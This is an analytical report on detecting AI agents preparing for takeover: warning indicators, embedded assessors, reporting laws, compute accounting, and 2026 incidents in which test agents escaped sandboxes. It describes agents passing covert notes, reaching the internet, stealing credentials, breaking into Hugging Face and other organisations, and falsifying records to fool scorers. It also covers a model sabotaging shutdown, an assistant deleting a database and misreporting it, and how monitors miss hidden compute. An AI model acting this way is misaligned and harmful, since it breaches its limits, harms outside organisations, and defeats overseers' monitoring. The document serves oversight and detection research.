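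Outsiders have a harder problem, because they mostly learn what the company chooses or has to tell them. The attorney general's complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the number came from OpenAI itself. A company that looks carefully and reports honestly will therefore appear more dangerous than one that does neither. Satellite monitoring of nuclear forces avoids this problem, because a rival's photographs don't depend on the records a state keeps.

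### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside their offices. This could make outsiders less dependent on the companies' own accounts. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI developers pledged to work with independent evaluators. But according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there were no standards yet for what such assessors should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

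Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more open of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it lets outsiders judge evidence that the company can't publish, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can redact things like customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

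These terms came from some hard bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, ten days before the METR announcement. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it does reserve the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

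OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment (whether models do what people intend) and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). It also reports that Goodfire will analyse the insides of models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviours such as deception.

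Apollo Research's task is the most closely related to warning. Over four months, its team of six will check four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that tough tests don't provoke models into trying, that models haven't tried during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

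Critics point out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI must approve in advance the people Apollo talks to, though assessors can ask for others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that METR's assignment is narrower than the one it proposed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

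Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs raised a more basic objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its assessors to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people can only sample an AI company's work. He was commenting from outside, but some evidence supports his view. The researchers who investigated OpenAI after July's intrusion had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were less reliable than people.

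Embedded assessors can see far more than an arms inspector who counts warheads on a missile, but they still need the company's consent. They are better suited to checking whether the company's monitoring works than to giving warning themselves, because a report that comes out after four months would come too late to stop an attempt that takes a week.

### Legal duties to report

Outsiders don't depend entirely on companies' goodwill for information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

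The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but defines these mainly by their consequences, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. Another category in the California law comes closer to covering preparations, because it requires a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody gets hurt. The deception must happen outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

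An AI that quietly collected credentials might not trigger either law until it did damage. California's rule on deception could apply earlier, but only after the developer had found the deception and judged it serious. When the state sued OpenAI in November, both of its claims rested on broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

### An attacker that wants to stay hidden

States sometimes want a rival to notice their preparations, as Nixon did in 1969. An AI planning a takeover would usually have no reason to want this, at least until it was strong enough to make threats. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. It compares a scheming AI to a stock trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks, so that from the outside he looks as lawful as an honest trader and more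 successful.

A good average detection rate can obscure how much hiding weakens a warning system. With the invented figures above and a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, a week without a signal reduces the chance of a preparation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200,000. If the AI knows what the signal is and avoids it so well that only 10 per cent of its preparations trigger it, a quiet week reduces the chance only to about 1 in 11,000, which is hardly any reassurance.

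Developers have tried to train this behaviour out of models. OpenAI and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, meaning that they deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to a task. In tests, special training reduced the rate from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for another model, but rare, serious failures remained. Part of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the models could sometimes tell that they were being tested, and other experiments found that this awareness made them behave better. OpenAI found no evidence at the time that models in public use could suddenly begin seriously harmful scheming. Both models tested are now well over a year old.

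Much of the worrying behaviour seen so far involves no plan for a takeover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers were trying to complete tasks. An AI like that may be careless about its traces, and so easy to catch. A company that catches it has found a real security problem, but a false alarm about takeover, because no preparation was under way. Catching many careless agents also doesn't show that the company would catch a careful one.

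Hiding can also create new evidence, because an agent has few innocent reasons to switch off a monitor or delete a log. But a careful AI could avoid this by using only the access it already has, just as the Soviet troops in Cuba hid their warheads by moving them in ordinary-looking convoys.

### A warning scale for loss of control

The most direct attempt to apply Cold War warning methods to AI is *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. It cites Patton's article and keeps his distinction between indicators and indications. It draws mainly on four closed meetings of AI companies, researchers and policy experts between April and October 2025, and proposes seven indicators.

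| Indicator | Meaning | Behaviour or acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to follow human ones | Behaviour |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight | Behaviour, sometimes as a way to gain access |
| Deception | Systematically causing people to believe false things | Behaviour |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Mostly behaviour |
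| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, human help or outside resources beyond its limits | Acquisition |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | Behaviour |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe after release, or modifying itself | Mostly behaviour |

Only unauthorised resource acquisition is mainly about getting what an AI would need for a takeover. It is the closest to a Cold War indicator such as moving warheads, because it is a step rather than a tendency. To detect it, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unusual requests to other software, unexpected network connections, odd requests for permissions and attempts to copy data out. For scheming, they suggest looking for gaps in a model's written reasoning or made-up justifications.

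The behaviours are still useful as indicators because they are evidence of what a model tends to do, and developers can test for them before release. Grabo's colleagues could not repeatedly test Soviet leaders in a simulated crisis. In a Palisade Research experiment that the framework cites, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. That suggests the model might resist being switched off, but it doesn't mean that any copy of it is preparing to take over.

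Some of the other evidence is weaker. The framework counts flaws in AI-written code as goal misgeneralisation, and cites a study that found security flaws in about 12 per cent of more than 7,700 files. Human programmers also write insecure code, so without a comparison with human-written code the figure is weak evidence of loss of control.

The framework then combines the evidence into a warning scale, in the spirit of DEFCON.

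| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Similar incidents across different uses, two or more indicators together, or signs that incidents are becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
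| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrections don't work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

One of the framework's own cases shows that the scale is hard to use. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case. Three indicators in one case meet a condition for Level 4, but they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2. The wording doesn't make clear whether Level 4 requires one condition or several.

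The three indicators also come from one episode and largely from the same false statements and fake records, so they strengthen the case for a loss of control much less than three independent signals would.

In the institute's *Q&A*, Ritika Verma suggests a simpler test for separating Levels 3 and 4, which is whether people can still reverse what has happened. The deleted database falls below Level 4 by that test because the damage was recoverable. This question is probably more useful to an official deciding whether to intervene, though it may be hard to answer during an incident.

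Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to name the current level. They acknowledge that by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it. Their framework doesn't set a period over which to count incidents, so old experiments count forever and the world can never return to Level 0. It also doesn't estimate how often each indicator appears when nothing is wrong. The KGB's RYaN catalogue had the same gaps.

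It would probably be better to keep separate scales for what models tend to do and what they are acquiring. A rise on the first would be a reason to strengthen safeguards over the coming months, while a rise on the second might be a reason to stop an agent today. To use the second scale, a company would first have to count the unusual permissions its agents request in a normal week.

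## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed about detection

Several organisations reported in 2026 that AI agents had gained access or resources without permission, mostly during tests. None of the agents is known to have been attempting a takeover, but the incidents are the best evidence so far on whether people would notice an AI preparing for one in time. In the largest incident, signals appeared weeks before the damage, and most of the delay in responding came from interpreting them and deciding whether to stop the agents.

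### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a software flaw. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents could fetch software packages from a shared store inside OpenAI's network, and they found ways to use it to message each other and eventually reach the internet.

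The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did, but OpenAI's alerts and how the company handled them were outside the investigation's scope. The public record of who noticed what inside OpenAI is therefore largely the company's own account.

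| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes for each other in the package store | No known response |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store and probed the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff judged that the test need not stop |
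| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found the break-in and took the store offline |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No known response |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
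| 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part in it |

The messaging began when an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Messages between agents that are meant to be isolated are a fairly distinctive sign, because ordinary work should rarely produce them. The first message also appeared early, 60 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

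Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board about a month before the first security alert. But OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still didn't know about the board or why it mattered.

The alert of 27 June went to the right people. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones get a response. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the store as a message board and to move through the network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a test of hacking skills is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, much as a military exercise looks like preparation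 for war.

The agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before the alert. Responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents had used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a few minutes after midnight (UTC) agents were on the internet again. The responders seem to have treated the episode as a software fault they could fix, and they did much less about the agents' tendency to look for such faults.

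According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, and roughly 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The board occupied part of an area of the store that held about 20 million entries. After a first look at a sample, METR thought that fewer than 5 per cent of the entries outside the board came from ordinary use. So normal activity was not hiding the agents' traces, and a simple count of new entries would probably have shown that something was wrong.

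### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, although it had no access to the agents' instructions or reasoning. Its security system uses a language model to sort alerts, and Hugging Face credits the system with connecting the signals that exposed the break-in.

Hugging Face probably connected the signs of the intrusion late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several layers of the company's defences produced signals, but that nobody raised the alert level or put the signals together during the attack. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation.

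The attack also began on a Saturday. Hugging Face's disclosure, published on Thursday 16 July, does not give the hour of the first alert but puts the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday or possibly Sunday. The agents' last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access and about two and a half days after the agents first read data from one of the company's servers. They had gone from running commands on a single server to having administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

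The attack left plenty of evidence, but much of it was hard to read. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation of how it reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions by combining its own records with logs recovered from an outside machine the agents had taken over. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that a fuller analysis later found. Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for this analysis, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

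Even then, neither company could explain the attack alone. Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not who was responsible, while OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know the agents had broken into another company. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that finally set off OpenAI's investigation concerned an attack on its own systems rather than on Hugging Face. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from agents attacking those systems in a later test. While tracing this activity the next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the companies might have taken much longer to make the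 connection.

OpenAI also responded slowly that day compared with how fast the agents acted. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Schneier, a security technologist, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. On 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion, so it couldn't have ruled out a Chinese one. A government could face the same uncertainty about an attack on a power grid, whereas observers who see a missile launcher leave a Russian garrison at least know whose it is.

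The public learned in stages what had happened. When Fortune (2026) covered Hugging Face's detailed timeline on 29 July, OpenAI was still promising to publish more of its own account in the coming weeks. It described the May and June warnings in August. A government relying on public statements would therefore have learned about the June alert more than a month late, well after the attack was over.

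### Unusual traffic

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) responded much more quickly once it had an alert. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine by an unusual route. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real, public software project. They ended every run of the test and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

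The agents had been active for much longer than an hour. AISI ran its hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and later found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, the earliest on 25 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of a long effort by one agent, which invented several people to press a maintainer of the software project to accept its code. AISI says its general security monitoring detected the traffic only after the fact, and that monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

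AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so their being online was not a warning sign. The route the data took was more distinctive, and the attack on a real software project that staff found next was more distinctive still. A port sweep inside a test network might be part of the test, but such an attack clearly isn't. This may be why AISI stopped its test at once when OpenAI had not. AISI was also acting a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when the field was alert to the danger.

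Outsiders could see some of the activity. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it on an isolated system. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left. The same kind of sign appeared at OpenAI in May.

Unusual traffic also exposed an agent in an earlier case, but the researchers misread it at first. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, a model built for programming tasks. Early one morning, a firewall at Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, reported a burst of security violations, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers assumed that they had misconfigured something or that an outsider had broken in. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and when the researchers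 compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code.

ROME's agent used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. Neither action was in its instructions or necessary for its tasks. The paper describes the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning.

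Of these cases, this one comes closest to an AI acquiring compute for itself. But the firewall detected the agent's network traffic, not the diversion of computing power. The account doesn't include how much the agent diverted or for how long. An agent that used the chips without an outside connection might not have set off the firewall.

### Break-ins that nobody noticed

On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be sealed off. It had received no alert, and began the search because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

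According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew this. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

One of Claude's actions did get a quick response from outside. Mythos 5 had published a harmful package in a public software registry, and the registry's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run the package, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. As far as is known, nobody traced the package to an AI test until Anthropic read its own records. The records also showed that the agent had tried and failed to get money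 for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. Money and accounts are among the resources an escaped AI would need.

In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed, including a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then searched roughly 481 million training and testing records. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. Anthropic (2026) reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

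The table compares how long it took before someone stopped the agents or, in Anthropic's case, found out what they had done.

| Case | First signal that people noticed | Who noticed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's network | Notes between agents and forbidden internet access | An internal team | 54 days from this sighting to the final stop, with a short break in early July |
| Hugging Face | Several security alerts taken together | Hugging Face | About two and a half days from the first data the agents read |
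| AISI | Unusual outgoing traffic | AISI's security team | About three days from the first action, one hour from the alert |
| Anthropic, three incidents | None at the time | Anthropic, in old records | Three months or more for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | None at the time | Anthropic, in old records | About seven months |
| ROME | Firewall alerts | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the researchers | Not published |

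The automatic alerts in these cases all came from general security or reliability tools designed to catch human intruders and technical faults. The agents' written reasoning would often have been much more informative, but nobody was reading it at the time.

### Changes to monitoring

Before July, OpenAI monitored written reasoning mainly in the agents that help its staff write code. It now also monitors the reasoning and actions of its frontier models during reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI says this system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

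This is plausible, since METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. But OpenAI made the claim when it already knew the details of the attack, and it gave no false alarm rate.

An extra day is useful only if someone acts on the alert. Two weeks before the breach, OpenAI's responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the test went on. OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts may therefore matter more than its new monitors. It now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If the alert of 27 June had counted as severe, this rule would presumably have stopped the test, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI is also working on ending tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

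Anthropic tested its new monitors on the records of its incidents. Monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably, but a set of monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic's researchers had made a similar mistake in July, when they reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. They later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and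 says it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. An overseer who reads an agent's reasoning therefore also needs to check that reasoning against the agent's actions.

The organisations have also changed their test environments. AISI is building a system to monitor tests as they run, and will require staff to justify internet access each time. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking. OpenAI has restricted its agents' network access and is adding decoys that should raise an alarm when an agent touches them. These changes should help against a repeat of the same behaviour, but it is much less clear how well they would work against an agent that knew about them.

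### Careless agents and missing cases

Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and OpenAI found that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face concluded that they had broken in to steal the solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Either way, they had little reason to consider human observers. Some agents falsified parts of their own records, but METR found that they did so to fool the scorer, not people.

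OpenAI might have taken even longer to find the break-in of late June if the AI had not overloaded a server it was secretly using and caused an outage. A more careful AI would have no reason to do that, so detecting one may take longer than it did in these cases. But the people involved were not expecting anything like this, and staff who have read about these incidents should recognise a message board between agents much sooner. Nobody can say yet which effect is larger.

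The models were also running without their normal safeguards, because the testers wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its coding product could cut the rate of attacks on outside systems by more than 99 per cent. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. They are more relevant to a developer's internal tests, where its newest models run first and often with the fewest restrictions. A model inclined to prepare a takeover might well start during those tests.

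The incidents also don't provide a base rate of such behavior per run or per week. Anthropic's first search found 6 bad runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. AISI found 10 in 122, or about 1 in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times the rate. AISI used different models and deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable by permitted means. A rate measured in one kind of test can't be used to estimate the rate in another, let alone the rate of takeover attempts.

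Both rates include only what the investigators found. Anthropic's first search missed one break-in, and its later, much larger search relied on Claude to judge which records were suspicious. METR also relied on AI agents for its analysis at OpenAI, and warned that these agents tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. Victims can't be relied on to notice intrusions either. Hugging Face discovered its intrusion, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not discovered theirs.

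AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour, and Anthropic has encouraged other AI companies to search their records, as it did. Until they do, nobody can tell whether a company with no reported incidents had none or hasn't looked.

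## Accounting for computing power

The searches of 2026 relied on records of what agents had done, and those records may not include an agent that nobody knows about. But a hidden agent still has to run on chips, and a company knows how many chips it owns. If the company can explain what each chip was doing, it can be fairly sure that nothing else was running on them.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) define compute accounting as checking how much computing a data centre does and whether declared work explains a high fraction of it, ideally all. They prefer to account for computing rather than electricity, which has many other uses, or algorithms and data, which are easy to hide because they take up so little space.

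The method works only for data centres the verifier already knows about. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden ones as a separate task. That search needs other tools, such as inspections to confirm that chips haven't gone to undeclared sites, interviews with builders and suppliers, and national intelligence.

### The balance

The calculation is a subtraction:

unexplained compute = total capacity over a period − verified work − verified idle time

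Computing power can be conveniently measured in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip for one hour. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If a verifier can confirm that 2.1 million were used for work and 276,000 were idle, 24,000 are unaccounted for, which is as much as 1,000 chips provide in a day. The remainder could be a hidden job or measurement error.

To measure total capacity, the verifier starts with an inventory. The owner declares its chips, perhaps in a registry, and inspectors check the declaration. They may also need to check how fast the chips are, because a manufacturer could be helping its own government cheat.

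Electricity meters on each server's supply can show when its chips are idle. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a further test, in which the verifier fills a machine's free memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it within a very short time. A machine that answers correctly and quickly enough has no room in its memory for a secret model. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun experimenting with this test, but it interrupts normal work. Filling a group of servers' working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling their drives would take hours.

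Verifying work is the hardest part. Job records list what supposedly ran, and a verifier can check them by re-running random pieces on a trusted machine and comparing the results. If 1 per cent of the entries are false, 300 random picks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. Re-running can't reveal a job missing from the records, which appears only as unaccounted-for computing time.

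The verifier then has to convert the confirmed work into chip-hours, which is difficult because chips may run at from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their theoretical speed. Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do it.

The verifier could assume that the work ran efficiently. It would then calculate the chip-hours explained by dividing the declared number of operations by the number a chip would do in an hour at the assumed efficiency. Suppose a company declares a training run of 10^25 operations on chips that can each do a theoretical maximum of 10^15 a second. If the verifier assumes the chips ran at 50 per cent of that maximum, the run accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. If they really ran at 40 per cent, the company used 6.9 million, and a fifth of its honest work looks unexplained. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent to avoid this, a company that achieves 50 per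 cent can use the spare chip-hours for undeclared work.

Another way is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. But the same power can support very different numbers of operations, depending on the kind of operation, the clock speed and the cooling. Chips also often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations in which the chips did 1.5 times as many.

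The verifier could compare a job's physical signature, such as how its power draw changes over time, with the signature that the declared job should produce. A cheater might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping the signature the same, and use the saved hours for something else.

### From proposals to a working classifier

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory. Developers would keep enough information to show inspectors which training run had produced each snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

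In 2024 Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, should keep records and sometimes enforce rules. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) summarises what these companies already record. They know what hardware each customer requested and for how long, and they measure network traffic and energy use. Some also measure how busy each chip is. They don't collect customers' code or data, because that would violate privacy.

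Since then, researchers have built and tested software that uses such measurements to work out what kind of job a chip is doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. The researchers took the readings once a second and did not look at the code, the data or the model.

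The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, totalling about 117 chip-hours. In 867 runs the chips trained a model, and in 421 of these the researchers tried to disguise the training. In another 352 the chips ran a finished model, which is called inference. The rest included cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 per cent of training and mislabelled 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Training is hard to disguise because it needs about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text.

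Rahman and Tajdari also tested the classifier on disguises it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of the training that they had spread over several chips. Its lowest detection rate was 42.6 per cent, for training that used LoRA, a method that changes a model by training a small set of additional weights. They had mixed this training with a lot of inference and used the classifier's internal details to design the disguise.

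Disguising the work sometimes left evidence that didn't appear in the chip's own readings. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket. The rest of the computer normally used 68 to 80 watts during AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, because they kept its ordinary processor busy.

These results are good, but the experiments were small. No run used more than eight chips, all the chips were Nvidia's, and real data centres do a wider variety of work. The results also depend on the assumption that nobody can forge the readings.

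Sensors outside the chip would be harder to deceive. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses 930 genuine and 680 deliberately deceptive recordings of the power going into an Nvidia H200 chip, each five seconds long. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies similar measurements to training hidden inside declared inference. The recordings contain ten million readings a second, so they could reveal patterns that Rahman and Tajdari's readings would miss.

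Much of the rest is still at the design stage. Cankaya proposes attaching simple devices to a data centre's network cables to record a fingerprint of all traffic. Inspectors could later demand random samples of the original traffic and re-run the computations that produced them. Companies already sell devices that copy network traffic, but nobody has shown that Cankaya's version would withstand a hostile government. Baker and colleagues think governments could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done.

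### What a 1 per cent error could hide

Even if a data centre's operator can account for 99 per cent of its computing, the other 1 per cent could still run AI agents. The table sets out the assumptions for estimating how many. One copy of a model can serve many agents, just as it can answer many users.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the data centre | 100,000 | Round number for illustration |
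| Unexplained share | 1% | Illustration |
| Chips per copy of the model | 8 | Partly supported: Rahman and Tajdari ran a model with 671 billion weights on at most 8 chips, but the largest models can need more |
| Agents per copy | 50 | A guess, with no published measurement behind it |

The unexplained 1,000 chips could hold 125 copies, which could run 6,250 agents, about nine times the roughly 700 that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If each copy needed 16 chips and served only 10 agents, the total would be about 620, which is still close to the number in that attack. The estimate could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

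To rule out 700 hidden agents under the original assumptions, the company would have to explain all but about 0.1 per cent of its computing, which would be very hard. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. The classifier isn't precise enough either. With a false alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips at a time if all 100,000 were doing inference, although a company could reduce this number by accepting more missed cases.

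The same 1 per cent error would matter much less under an international agreement. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for states that want to check each other's large AI projects, defined as those using thousands of chips for several months. An American order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025 had required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Running at half speed, 1,000 chips capable of 10^15 operations a second would need more than six years to reach that number. Newer chips would be faster, but Seferis and Fist regard a delay of three years or more as effectively safe, because the rest of the field would have moved on. An error that is tolerable in a treaty could still leave room for hundreds or thousands of unauthorised agents.

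### When the suspect is an AI inside the data centre

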